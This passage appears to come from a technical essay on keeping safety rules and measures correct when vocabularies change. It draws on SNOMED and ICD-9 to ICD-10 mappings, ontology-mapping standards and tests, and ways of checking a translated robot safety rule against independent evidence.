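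|---|---|---|---|
| Pain of breast | omits the old records | returns them | yes |
| Pain of left breast | omits the old records | returns them | no, only some |

The settings can't distinguish the two queries because they select old concepts by type of association. HISTORY-MAX is a lenient translation because an old concept qualifies if any of its successors matches. A strict translation would require every successor to match. It would return the old records for the first query, where HISTORY-MIN and HISTORY-MOD wrongly omit them, but not for the second.

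The strict version is reliable only if the list of successors is complete. The draft guidance helps by letting editors use POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO only if every old record fits one of the listed concepts, with no meaning added or lost. The engineers who listed possible meanings of "speed" had no such assurance. Even with a complete list, the old code doesn't show which breast hurt, so somebody has to consult the notes or ask the patient before recoding a record.

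The choice of setting also depends on what the query is for. SNOMED International suggests HISTORY-MIN for clinical decision support because it values precision there. But software meant to warn doctors about patients with breast pain will then give no warning for patients with the old code, and nobody will see that anything is missing.

### Exact, close, broader and narrower

A successor can also be retired, so programs sometimes have to follow a chain of associations. SNOMED International's *SAME_AS* gives rules for this. For instance, if A is the same as B and B is replaced by C, then A is replaced by C. This rule sensibly links A to C by the weaker of the two associations.

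A rule in SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY* is more doubtful. If A is replaced by B, and B is possibly equivalent to C or D, the rule makes A possibly equivalent to C or D. But A and B never meant the same thing, so nobody has shown that every record of A fits C or D without a change of meaning. POSSIBLY REPLACED BY would describe the result more accurately.

People face the same difficulty when they link terms from separate ontologies. These links are *mappings*, and many curators describe them with relations from W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a standard for vocabularies on the web:

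- *Exact match*: people can confidently use the two concepts interchangeably across a wide range of information retrieval applications.
- *Close match*: they can do so in some of these applications.
- *Broad match*: the second concept is broader than the first.
- *Narrow match*: the second concept is narrower than the first.

The standard allows programs to chain exact matches but not close ones, because small errors can add up. Suppose five factories define "near" as within 2.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8 m. An engineer might reasonably accept any one of these definitions as a close match for the next. But a program that chained all four matches would turn a rule that protects people within 2 m into one that protects them only within 0.8 m.

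*A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which a user searched a mapping service for "free limb". Following the service's links for one step led to "limb", which was right. Following them for two steps led to several good matches, but also to "extremities", which usually means hands or feet. The service had stored the links as plain cross-references, which didn't record whether a term was an exact match or merely related.

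Chains of exact matches can also fail. If each of five links has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time. "Exact" here also refers to searching for information, so two terms that work well as a match in a search may still differ in a case that matters to a safety rule. W3C warns that curators would usually be wrong to restate such matches as logical equivalences.

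Sources agree less about broader and narrower matches. W3C doesn't allow programs to chain them, but Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* does, on the grounds that the result will nearly always be true. That may be good enough for a search tool, but in a safety rule even a correct broader match needs care, because its effect depends on where the term appears. A broader "near" makes Rule A stricter, but it would make a rule like "the robot may skip its warning signal when near is yes" more permissive.

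### Recording who made a mapping and why

Matentzoglu and colleagues found that many projects publish their mappings as a table with two columns, one for each term. A reader can't tell whether a pair is exact, who chose it, or whether a missing pair was rejected or never considered. Their standard, SSSOM, adds columns for this information. Version 0.9 allows 38 entries for each mapping and requires four of them: the two terms, the relation between them, and the type of evidence. The evidence can be a similarity between names, a logical proof, a human judgement, a computed similarity of meaning, or a mixture.

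Other entries record the author, the reviewer, a confidence score, the tool and the versions of the two ontologies. For a revised world model, the versions should also be compulsory. "Near exactly matches near" could be true of the first and second releases and false of the third, and the compulsory entries would look the same either way. A later addition to the standard, described in Mapping Commons' *derived_from*, records which mappings a program chained to produce a new one, so a reviewer can find every result that depended on an incorrect mapping.

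SSSOM version 0.9 links one term to one term and assumes that the mapping always holds. The robot's engineers could use it to map "speed" to "base speed", but not to "the faster of base speed and arm speed", and they couldn't say that a mapping holds only while the arm is folded. Matentzoglu and colleagues kept the format simple because they expected complicated entries to lead to more mistakes, though they were drafting an extension for complex expressions.

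### Three ways for a concept to drift

A mapping can go out of date even if nobody edits it, because one of its terms may change. *Concept drift* is a general name for such changes. *Release Early, Release Often* (2015) analyses a concept's meaning as its label, its *intension* (the properties that define it) and its *extension* (the things that belong to it). Each can change while the other two stay the same, at least as far as anyone can see:

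| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | The engineers rename "speed" to "velocity" |
| Definition | They redefine "speed" from the speed of the base to the speed of the fastest part, but the arm has always been folded, so every logged reading keeps its value |
| Known members | Researchers find 2,000 more phosphoproteins |

The second kind is the hardest to detect because tools that compare names or old data find no difference. The change shows up only in the definition, or when the arm first unfolds.

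Labels can also move to a different concept. Mondo's procedure describes how OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, may add a "1" to the name of a disease and give the old name to a new group that includes it. This happened with permanent neonatal diabetes mellitus. A program that matched terms by name would then replace the disease with the group.

*Release Early, Release Often* divides a concept's defining properties into essential ones, which can't change if it is to remain the same concept, and others, which can. If "measured from the robot's base" is essential to "near", the redrawn version is a different concept with the same name. Otherwise, "near" has only drifted. Somebody has to decide which properties are essential, preferably before the first revision, when there isn't yet a change to defend.

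Software can find some changes by comparing releases. *How do Ontology Mappings Change in the Life Sciences?* (2012) lists the operations that a tool called COntoDiff reports, including splits, merges and substitutions. If a new release changed the boundary of the category "near", COntoDiff would probably report only a changed attribute, as it would for a corrected spelling.

### Testing mappings by their consequences

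Another way to test mappings is to treat them as logical statements, combine them with both ontologies, and check the result for problems using a *reasoner*, a program that works out logical consequences. There are two standard tests.

The first is *coherence*, which requires that every class could have at least one member. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues found violations in the UMLS Metathesaurus, which links more than a hundred medical vocabularies. One of these, FMA, classifies lymphokines as proteins. Another, the NCI Thesaurus, classifies therapeutic lymphokines as pharmacologic substances, a class that cannot share members with its protein class. The Metathesaurus equated FMA's lymphokines with NCI's therapeutic lymphokines, and also equated the two protein classes, so the lymphokine classes could have no members. With all the mappings between FMA and NCI included, the reasoner ran for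 almost 70 hours and found more than 15,000 classes that had to be empty.

As with DOLCE's empty categories, rules about an empty class are trivially true. If a bad mapping made it impossible for anything to count as a moving part, the robot would satisfy "no moving part comes within 1 m of a person" whatever it did.

The second test, the *conservativity principle*, is that mappings shouldn't create new relations between classes of the same ontology. It is related to conservative extension, which no algorithm can decide in general for the full version of OWL. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) therefore uses a weaker test, checking only for new subclass relations.

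In the Metathesaurus, both "joint" and "set of joints" in FMA map to "joint structure" in SNOMED CT. These mappings make a joint equivalent to a set of joints, which FMA doesn't imply. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues show that when all the mappings are equivalences, a program can test one ontology together with the mappings by finding two of its terms that map to the same target, then using a reasoner to check whether the terms were already equivalent. The same test would catch the error if an engineer mapped both "gate" and "door" to "access", which would make them equivalent. It wouldn't catch a mapping from the old "near" to the new "near".

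### How many violations there are

Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, applied both tests to IES and HQDM, two ontologies used with British government data. An expert had listed 13 pairs of closely matching terms. Rovai read them as exact equivalences, which the W3C standard advises against but which users of mappings often do, and then tried the output of two matching programs, LogMap and LogMapLt:

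| Mappings | Newly empty classes | New subclass relations within one ontology |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 13 pairs, as equivalences | 100 | 218 |
| LogMap's 24 mappings | 87 | 103 |
| LogMapLt's 36 mappings | 214 | 112 |
| Rovai's repaired version of the expert's pairs | 0 | 0 |

The merged ontology with the expert's pairs still passed a consistency check, even though classes such as "witness" and "arresting officer" could no longer have members. The check requires only that the axioms don't contradict one another outright.

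These figures come from one pair of ontologies, and Rovai ran a 2021 release of the matching programs with default settings, so they don't show how often mappings fail in general. Still, a shared name can mislead badly. Both programs equated "event" in IES with "event" in HQDM, but an IES event lasts for some time and has participants, while an HQDM event is an instant. As a result, every HQDM activity became instantaneous.

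Rovai's repair keeps the expert's pairs but weakens some of them. For example, every IES "entity" is an HQDM "individual", but if every individual were also an entity, arrests and 103 other IES classes would become kinds of entity. The repair therefore keeps only the first direction, replacing an exact match with a broader one. Standard repair methods tend to delete a problematic mapping, which also removes the information that the two terms are related.

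Testing or approving the mappings one at a time isn't enough, because engineers could miss problems that arise only when mappings are combined. Rovai also mapped IES to BFO, a very general ontology, and found that equating an IES "entity" with a BFO "material entity" did no harm by itself but emptied 101 classes when combined with three other mappings.

Passing both tests doesn't make a mapping correct. When Rovai gave LogMap the expert's pairs of classes to repair, the repaired mapping passed but classified every HQDM individual as an IES entity, including activities, which IES treats separately. The reasoner couldn't detect the error because IES has no axiom making any two of its 511 classes disjoint.

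### When the old ontology is wrong

The conservativity principle assumes that each ontology was right about its own classes. But a new relation may be one the old ontology should have had all along, as the repair of SUMO showed. For example, the Metathesaurus also makes "joint" equivalent to "articulation" within the NCI Thesaurus, which had treated them as separate classes. Anatomists use "articulation" as another word for a joint, so the mappings may be right and the thesaurus may lack the equivalence. The test flags this pair in the same way as "joint" and "set of joints", so someone who knows anatomy has to judge whether each equivalence is correct.

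Coherence violations can have the same cause. Rovai found that 39 of HQDM's 229 classes could not have any instances, even before anything was mapped to them. A single mapping onto one of those 39 caused all 100 cases in which an IES class became unable to have instances. Redirecting that mapping to a broader HQDM class fixed all 100 IES classes but not the defect in HQDM.

The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistakes. *Towards semantic interoperability* reports that combining a repaired set of biomedical ontologies with a new one about coronavirus diseases produced 8,346 empty classes from just seven axioms. A team that kept deleting mappings until no empty classes remained could lose many good mappings and leave all seven axioms in place.

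## What was lost when diagnosis codes moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10

On 1 October 2015, the US government required hospitals to switch all at once from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to the tenth when reporting diagnoses and procedures. Insurers use these codes to decide what to pay, researchers use them to find patients, and a federal agency uses them to count how often hospitals harm people. All of them had written their rules in the old codes.

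The American version of the ninth revision, ICD-9-CM, had 14,567 codes for diagnoses, and its successor, ICD-10-CM, had 69,823, according to Utter, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Conversion of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's Quality Indicators*. A separate new system for procedures replaced 3,882 codes with 71,974. Most of the change was therefore splitting, but the new codes also merged and redrew some categories. The first example below comes from Utter and colleagues and the others from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), a user's guide:

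| Change | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM |
|---|---|---|
| Split | One code for ulcerative colitis with no further detail | Seven codes, depending on complications |
| Merge | Six codes for an abortion complicated by shock, depending on whether it was legal and complete | One code |
| Redrawn category | "Toxic encephalopathy" doesn't cover toxic encephalitis or toxic myelitis | "Toxic encephalopathy" covers both |
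| New basis for dividing cases | Spotting in pregnancy, by episode of care | Spotting in pregnancy, by trimester |

The last row has the same problem as the robot's "near", because neither the old value nor the new one determines the other.

### Two tables that aren't inverses

The government published two tables to link the systems, called the *General Equivalence Mappings* (GEMs). The forward table lists every old code with its plausible new codes, and the backward table lists every new code with its plausible old ones. Each table leaves out target codes that aren't a plausible translation of any source code, so reversing the forward table doesn't produce the backward one. People often call such a table a *crosswalk*, but the National Center for Health Statistics rejects the word for the GEMs because it suggests that the mapping is the same in both directions.

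Each row of a table pairs two codes and has three flags:

- *Approximate* means that no target code, or combination of codes, has the same essential meaning. This flag is on for most entries.
- *No map* means that the target system has nothing suitable. ICD-9-CM had no codes for taking too little of a drug, for example, so the new codes for this have no old counterpart.
- *Combination* means that the translation needs several codes together. "Severe sepsis with septic shock" is one code in ICD-10-CM but two in ICD-9-CM.

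With the "no map" flag, a program can easily find codes that, like the robot's "fault" states, have no old counterpart.

The flags can't supply detail that the old codes lack. One old code covers the traumatic amputation of both feet but doesn't record whether each amputation was partial or complete. ICD-10-CM records this for each foot, so the old code has four possible translations. Someone converting a few records can check the patients' notes. For an analyst with only the codes, the guide suggests adopting a documented rule, such as always using the codes for partial amputation. The converted data would be consistent, but every one of these amputations would be recorded as partial.

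### Two codes there and back

Utter and colleagues trace the split of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, through the tables. The forward table maps the old code 556.9, "ulcerative colitis", to K51.90, "ulcerative colitis, without complications", and the backward table maps K51.90 to 556.9. The pair is still not a perfect match, because the backward table also maps six other new codes to 556.9, including K51.911, for colitis with rectal bleeding.

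If a patient's record has the ICD-10 code K51.911, converting it to ICD-9 and back gives K51.90, which replaces "with rectal bleeding" with "without complications". This is worse than losing the detail, because the record is now false. Converting an old record from ICD-9 to ICD-10 can introduce the same error, since 556.9 doesn't specify whether the patient had complications. The robot's engineers would make this mistake if they converted an old reading of "fast" to "base fast, arm stopped". Anyone who later searched the logs for accidents involving the arm would find records wrongly showing that the arm was stopped.

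*Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses post-transition* (Boyd, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example. The ICD-10-CM code for a benign tumour in an unspecified breast maps back to the ICD-9 code for a benign breast tumour, which maps forward only to the ICD-10-CM code for the right breast.

The guide describes a method called *reverse lookup* for translating a rule rather than a record. The user collects every new code that the backward table maps to a given old code. For 556.9, this finds all seven colitis codes, while the forward table finds only one. A rule about colitis patients translated with the forward table alone would miss everyone with a recorded complication.

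Reverse lookup gives an exact translation when each new code has only one old counterpart, and a lenient one otherwise. For example, the category "toxic encephalopathy" was redrawn when its code changed from 349.82 to G92. The backward table lists three approximate counterparts for G92: 349.82 and the old codes for toxic encephalitis and toxic myelitis. If a rule applied only to 349.82, reverse lookup would replace that code with G92, and the rule would now also cover the other two conditions. The strict translation would leave out G92, so the rule would miss all the patients it was meant for.

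The guide says that the meanings of the codes don't determine which of the three old codes to choose for G92. Users may pick the one with the closest description or the one that hospitals recorded most often. If an old rule treats all three alike, any of them will do. Clarke and colleagues apply the same test to merged states. In what appears to be a mistake, the guide suggests mapping G92 to 323.72 for research on toxic encephalitis, although its own list gives that code as toxic myelitis.

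Categories called "other" are especially easy to change by accident, because they shrink whenever a neighbouring condition gets its own code. In the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2015), an earlier edition of the guide, the old code for microscopic blood in the urine has two new counterparts, "benign essential" and "other". By 2018 there were three, because cases without symptoms had their own code. "Other microscopic hematuria" kept its name but no longer covered those cases. The 2018 guide lists all three counterparts, but the count in its explanation is still two.

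### How common convoluted codes are

Boyd and colleagues sort codes into five patterns according to what happens when someone follows them through both tables. They had first done this in the forward direction, where 36% of the old diagnosis codes were "convoluted", meaning that old and new codes formed a tangle in which the links often didn't lead back to where they started. The share ranged from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. The 2015 study started from the new codes instead:

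| Pattern | Where a new code leads | New codes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | To one old code, which leads back to it | 4,127 | 6% |
| Class to subclass | To narrower old codes | 536 | 1% |
| Subclass to class | To a broader old code | 7,478 | 11% |
| Convoluted | Into a tangle of old and new codes | 57,013 | 82% |
| No mapping | Nowhere | 669 | 1% |

The jump from 36% to 82% mostly reflects how the tables work. According to Boyd and colleagues, the forward table contains only 24% of the new codes, so the other 76% can't lead back to themselves, however sensible their links are. Injuries and external causes, such as falls and traffic accidents, account for 41,745 of the convoluted codes, but about two-thirds of the codes in other categories are convoluted too.

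The patterns show where a translation could go wrong, but whether it does depends on the rule being translated. For example, the code for colitis with rectal bleeding is convoluted by this definition, because its ICD-9 counterpart maps only to colitis without complications. This doesn't affect a count of all colitis patients, but it makes a count of complications meaningless.

Counting codes also gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. The researchers in the forward study therefore looked at 24,008 visits to 217 emergency departments, where convoluted codes accounted for 27% of the costs. The share of codes and the share of money differed more in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, which found that 43% of the codes internists commonly use could cause financial or administrative trouble, but that these codes accounted for only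 14% of internists' reimbursements. A team revising a safety specification could similarly start with the predicates that its rules use most, or those that guard against the worst accidents.

The difficulty of translation also depends on its direction. Diseases of the ear were among the five hardest groups to translate backward, from ICD-10 to ICD-9, but not forward, and Boyd and colleagues suggest that analysts consider converting such data forward. They also warn against relying on one table. The backward table contains only 70% of the ICD-9 codes, so a researcher who searches old records with it alone could miss patients with the other 30%. When they searched for asthma patients, even the combined tables missed three ICD-9 asthma codes.

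### Patient safety indicators

A *patient safety indicator* counts a kind of harm that may result from hospital care, such as bleeding after surgery or an accidental cut during a procedure. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes these indicators as part of a set of 101 measures of health care. Hospitals use the measures to improve care, and some insurers use them to decide payments.

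The indicators are probably the closest real counterpart to a translated safety specification. Their definitions use 212 sets of codes, each standing for a clinical concept, as an atomic predicate stands for a set of states. The indicator for bleeding after surgery, for instance, counts a patient who has both a diagnosis from one set and a treatment from another. Utter and colleagues point out that the set of treatments can be broad because the diagnosis already narrows the cases. A translator therefore has to look at the whole indicator as well as each set. Unlike a specification, an indicator measures a rate and forbids nothing, and nobody proves that a hospital will meet it.

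As with a rule that contains "not", the effect of a mistake depends on where it occurs. A hospital looks safer if the translation loses a code from the list of harms, but it may look more dangerous if the lost code was used to exclude patients.

Before the switch, Boyd, Yang and colleagues translated the indicators with the GEMs and compared the results with the government's recommended new codes in *Challenges and remediation for Patient Safety Indicators in the transition to ICD-10-CM* (2014). They predicted the effect using data from 1,446,581 visits to 399 hospitals. Of the 23 types of indicator, three had straightforward mappings, 15 had convoluted ones and five had none, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ICD-10 switch may raise issues for adverse event reporting*. In five direct comparisons, the study found substantial errors in what hospitals would report.

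One cause was a change in how the codes divide up cases. The old codes for an accidental puncture or laceration focused on the procedure, while the new ones focus on the organ, and the researchers expected this to cause under-reporting. UIC Today's *New ICD-10 coding system may cloud hospital safety* explains that a haemorrhage code was similarly split into codes for particular organs. An indicator that includes only some of those organs will miss cases involving the others, even though each code on its list is correct.

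After the transition, a hospital that had improved could look worse because an indicator with the same name now counted different cases. In Health Data Management's *Accuracy of Patient Safety Indicators at Risk from ICD-10 Transition*, the researchers also warn that the change could reward people for choosing translations that improve the statistics without helping patients. The same incentive exists whenever several translations are defensible and the people being judged choose among them. The researchers recommend setting out an unambiguous strategy for every old code, or else withdrawing or replacing the indicator.

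These predictions were made before hospitals had used the new codes, while AHRQ was still working on its official definitions. The study shows that an automatic translation and an official one can differ substantially, but we can't judge how accurate the final indicators were from the size of the predicted errors.

### The official rewrite

Utter and colleagues carried out the official conversion. They drew up lists of candidate codes using the GEMs in both directions, including reverse lookup, and asked ten groups, totaling 77 clinicians, coders and other specialists, to review them. The specialists recommended deleting some candidates and adding codes that the GEMs had missed. A smaller team reviewed these recommendations, and Utter and colleagues did a final check for consistency.

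The team added or deleted codes in 115 of the 212 sets (54%). Some deletions were obvious to a human reviewer, such as a code for the wrong sex or a code for adults in a set about children. Others required specialist knowledge. The new procedure codes don't include the diagnosis, so "aneurysm repair" has no direct equivalent, and some operations that had a single code now need several. The team also asked surgeons whether some procedures in the new system were physically possible.

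The 54% shows that even a careful automatic search usually left something for people to correct. It doesn't measure how much the changes mattered, because a set counts as changed whether the team removed one rare code or most of the list.

The team sorted the recommendations into three levels:

1. *Legacy* changes removed codes that had never belonged to the old concept. They kept the new indicator as close as possible to the old one.
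2. *Enhanced* changes used the extra detail in the new codes to express the original purpose better.
3. *Deferred* changes would have reopened decisions about the indicator's design, so the team left them for later.

Offering both a legacy version and an enhanced version is a good model for revising a specification, because it separates keeping the old meaning from improving on it. Users can choose the legacy version to follow a trend across the switch, or the enhanced version to get the best measure. The revision of UML's constraints didn't make this separation.

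The legacy and enhanced versions differed in only 46 of the 212 sets, but those differences affected 67 of the 101 measures because many measures share sets. Even the legacy version was rarely identical to the original. Utter and colleagues say that clinical concepts in the two systems don't fully match, and that they sometimes had to reformulate an indicator.

The conversion of Medicare's payment groups seems to have gone more smoothly. Mills, Butler and colleagues (2013) estimated that the new codes would reduce payments to hospitals by only 0.04% overall, though the effect varied between groups. Hospitals hadn't started using the new codes, so the researchers had to convert old data, and the estimate depended critically on how they did it. A test like this can be circular, because if the same table converts both the rules and the data, its mistakes may cancel out and the results will agree.

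### Breaks on 1 October 2015

Disease rates don't usually change overnight, so a sudden change in recorded diagnoses at the switch to ICD-10 probably comes from the codes. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* reports such changes in inpatient data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They ranged from a fall of 8.9% for arrhythmias to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. Changes of this size could hide a real improvement in care or make it look as if care had improved when it hadn't.

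A trend can stay smooth even when the codes are translated badly. Suppose the old code list found 100 patients, and the new list misses 20 of them but includes 20 others. The total is still 100, but a fifth of the patients are different.

AHRQ advises researchers to look for shifts quarter by quarter, in individual codes and in groups of codes. Its own analysis used inpatient data from 24 states and emergency data from 17 states for 2013 to 2015. Those data include only one quarter after the switch, too short a period to distinguish a lasting break from coders' early difficulties with the new system.

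AHRQ (2017) labelled its new indicator software a "beta" version to warn users that results might differ significantly from those under the old codes. Five years later, AHRQ still warned in its *Patient Safety Indicators (PSI), Log of Coding Updates and Revisions* (2022) that, despite a careful review, users should expect differences between the last ICD-9 version and the ICD-10 releases.

The simplest advice comes from Yves Lussier, who worked on the 2014 study. In *Patient Safety Indicators Likely To Change Under New ICD-10 Coding*, he says people should compare trends in adverse events only within the period of one coding system. This avoids false comparisons, but it can't show whether hospitals became safer across the switch.

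*Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US Across the Transition*, a study of life-threatening complications of childbirth from 2012 to 2019, tried to preserve the longer trend. The researchers mapped the codes in both directions and then corrected both lists. They added 23 codes to the ICD-9 list and removed 11, and they added 83 codes to the ICD-10 list and removed 16. Revising the old list too makes sense for comparing periods, since it may have had its own mistakes. If the old list were part of a safety rule, revising it would change the requirement and need separate approval.

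The study also tracked deaths in hospital, which don't depend on diagnosis or procedure codes. If recorded complications jump at the switch and deaths don't, the change in codes is a likely explanation. The robot's engineers could use injuries or emergency stops in the same way, provided they record them without the variables that changed.

### How researchers map codes now

Researchers still have to combine records from before and after the switch, and some countries are now moving to ICD-11. A 2026 review by Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues, *Mapping Different Versions of the International Classification of Diseases*, found 25 articles that described their methods for mapping codes and assessing the result. Most used American data.

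In 22 of the 25 articles (88%), the method was mainly manual. The other three combined manual work with software that compared texts or reasoned about concepts, and none was fully automatic. Even when a program applied the GEMs, the review counted the method as manual because people had made the tables. The review also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, and its search ended in June 2024, so it can't show what current AI systems can do.

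All the articles acknowledged that mapping loses information, but 12 of them (48%) did nothing further about it. Four relied on a basic safeguard such as expert review, and nine (36%) used two or more safeguards. The safeguards include:

- marking which mappings are complex
- falling back to a broader category when the detailed code is uncertain
- using a category such as "other" or "unspecified"
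- choosing the most reasonable code when there is no proper match

Using a broader category is often the most faithful of these options. If an analyst shortens both K51.90 and K51.911 to K51.9, the record still shows colitis but no longer indicates whether there were complications. Choosing the most reasonable code keeps the record in use, but it can add a false detail, as the forward table does with colitis.

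The evidence that safeguards help is suggestive at best. Ahmed and colleagues report relatively consistent mappings in most of the articles with several safeguards, but also in some articles with none. Nobody assigned the methods at random, and the articles covered different diseases. Of the nine articles the review cites for trends across a change of codes, five found consistent trends and four didn't.

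The official tables are also getting older. Boyd and colleagues warned in 2015 that the government didn't plan to maintain the GEMs indefinitely, and *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* gives 2018 as the year of the last release. Codes added to ICD-10-CM since then have no entry, so anyone linking them to old records has to extend the tables.

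### Coding the same record twice

A better test is *dual coding*, in which people code the same medical record in both systems without using a mapping table. An analyst can then apply the old rule to the old codes and the translated rule to the new codes and see which patients get different results.

In 2013, AHRQ said that it would test over the following year, as dual-coded data became available, whether the conversion had materially changed the indicators. But according to Utter and colleagues, researchers and developers never received any large dual-coded datasets, so they had to use small local or regional ones. *ICD-10 Implementation* (Romano, 2016) lists preliminary findings on data from Washington State, followed by a reassessment at an academic health system after changes to the indicators. Cost was one obstacle. Boyd and colleagues wrote that consultants recommended dual coding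 for a few months around the switch, but that very few organisations could afford it.

Only three of the 25 articles in the 2026 review used dual-coded data, although its discussion counts two. Each measured something different:

- One calculated *comparability factors*. A factor of 100 means that the new codes find as many cases as the old ones, and a lower number means that they find fewer. The results ranged from 16.2 to 118.0, depending on the condition. At the low end, the new codes found about 16 cases for every 100 under the old ones.
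- Another tested a mapping from ICD-10-CM to ICD-11. Of the codes that the method proposed, 80.2% were correct, and it found 70.4% of all the correct codes.
- The third compared dual-coded records with the GEMs and with a related set of tables for billing. Most mappings were reproducible, but many of the one-to-one mappings were only approximate.

An analyst can check in the individual records whether ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes identify the same patients. Neither a smooth trend nor a comparability factor of 100 shows that they do.

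Dual coding has its own source of error because coders don't always agree. In the third study, some mismatches reflected differences in how coders interpreted a record. If one person codes a record in ICD-9-CM and another codes it in ICD-10-CM, a mismatch could come from either the codes or the coders. A hospital could estimate how much comes from the coders by having two people code some of the records in the same system, although that would add to the cost.

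## Testing a translation against independent evidence

Dual coding is informative because the second set of codes comes from the patient's record and not from a mapping table. Engineers who translate a safety specification need evidence of this kind too, because of an argument about what formal checks can show:

1. A formal check compares formal objects with one another, such as a translated rule with a list of axioms.
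2. What an author meant by an old term goes beyond what the old model says about it.
3. A translation can therefore pass every formal check and still have the wrong meaning.

### How strong the argument is

The first premise has wide support. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, writes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent is informal and the specification is formal. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that has to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their test set has 182 programs whose specification doesn't match the English requirement, and the verifier accepts all 182. (The set includes only mismatches that a verifier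 accepts, so this doesn't show how common they are.)

A language model can compare the English with the formula, which a verifier can't do. But its answer is a judgement, not a proof, so the translation's correctness is still an assumption.

The second premise is true of most terms in a safety rule, but not all. If the engineers had defined "near" as a certain scanner outputting 1, and cared about nothing else, the old model would contain the whole meaning. But Rule A exists to protect people, and a model with one speed variable can't express whether a fast arm on a stationary base counts. If the rule's author never considered such a robot, they may not have had an intended answer for a translation to get wrong.

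One response is to make the intent more explicit. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a range of ways to do this, from a few tests to a complete specification. The engineers could add an axiom that speed means the speed of the fastest part, and a prover would then reject "base speed" as a translation. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a part, including whether a box in the gripper does. But that is easier to decide than whether a whole formula captures what its author wanted, so the axiom is worth adding.

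The other reply is that people can find errors without proving that none remain. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues agree that nobody can prove a specification correct, but they found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems. One bug, in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, would have let the specification accept a program that encrypted every message as a single zero byte.

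The swap of gate and door shows only that a bad translation can pass. A single state on which the author rejects the translated rule's verdict is still enough to refute a translation.

### Replaying old verdicts

The simplest test is to take cases already classified under the old rule, describe each one in the new variables, and check whether the translated rule gives the same result. The new description should come from a separate record, such as video or the arm's motor logs. If the engineers calculate it with the correspondence they are testing, an error in that correspondence may affect both the description and the translated rule, and the test may miss it.

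Suppose they replay 300 cases and find no disagreement. If the translation were wrong in a proportion p of cases, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 cases. Even 1% may be too high, because a monitor that gives a verdict every second would be wrong 36 times an hour at that rate.

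The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Three hundred readings from five minutes of one log are not independent, because each is almost a copy of the one before. If the arm stayed folded throughout the old logs, the cases are not representative either. "Base speed" and "the faster of the two speeds" are then equal in every case, and replaying more of the logs provides no evidence about states that never occurred in them.

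Rare states cause nearly as much trouble. If the arm swings fast beside a person while the base is slow or stopped in one case out of 1,000, a random sample of 300 cases has a 74% chance of including none of them. A translation that gets all of them wrong would then usually pass the test.

Logs from a safe robot also contain few violations. If the old controller always obeyed Rule A, every logged verdict is "permitted", so a translation that permits everything will match them all. The engineers have to add cases that the old rule forbade, either simulated or worked out on paper, and calculate the error limit for these separately.

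### Asking about a state where two translations disagree

Engineers can learn more from fewer cases by choosing ones on which the candidate translations disagree. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist, can find these cases. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) use two queries to compare two policies for access to cloud data. One looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second denies, and the other for the reverse. If neither query has a solution, the policies are equivalent.

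Take two translations of Rule A after the split of speed:

- Maximum: when near is yes, neither base speed nor arm speed is fast.
- Base only: when near is yes, base speed is not fast.

The solver finds no state that "maximum" permits and "base only" forbids. It finds 8 states, out of 72, that "base only" permits and "maximum" forbids. In all 8, near is yes, the arm is fast, and the base is stopped or slow. The gate and door can each be open or shut.

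Half of these would make poor questions, because the gate is open and the author may object to the state because of Rule B. So the engineers add "gate is shut" to the query, and the solver returns a state with near yes, base stopped, arm fast, and both gate and door shut. They ask the author, "A person is standing 1.5 m from the base. The base is still and the arm is swinging fast. Does Rule A forbid this?" A yes rules out "base only", and a no rules out "maximum".

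*FOREST* (2020) describes a tool that chooses between candidate text patterns by asking the user about an input on which they disagree. If one candidate pattern for dates allows days up to 31 and another allows days up to 32, the tool asks the user whether "32/08/1996" is valid.

With a second question, the engineers can separate all four readings of "speed":

| State, with a person near and the gate shut | Faster of the two | Base | Arm | Slower of the two |
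|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base stopped, arm fast | forbids | permits | forbids | permits |
| Base fast, arm stopped | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |

Each pair of answers fits exactly one column. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) extends the idea to multiple-choice questions. Each remaining candidate matches exactly one option, so the user's choice eliminates every candidate that matches a different option.

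The solver can only distinguish between readings that somebody has listed. All four readings permit a slow base with a slow arm, so the solver will never propose that state, even though the two motions together could make the gripper move fast. It can therefore help to ask about a few states on which all the readings agree.

The method also depends on the person who answers. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that only the user can confirm that a specification matches their intent, because nobody else knows it. But users make mistakes, and the way engineers present a question can greatly affect the answer. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, people reviewing a change to an access policy got the hardest part right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a readable summary of what the policies allowed.

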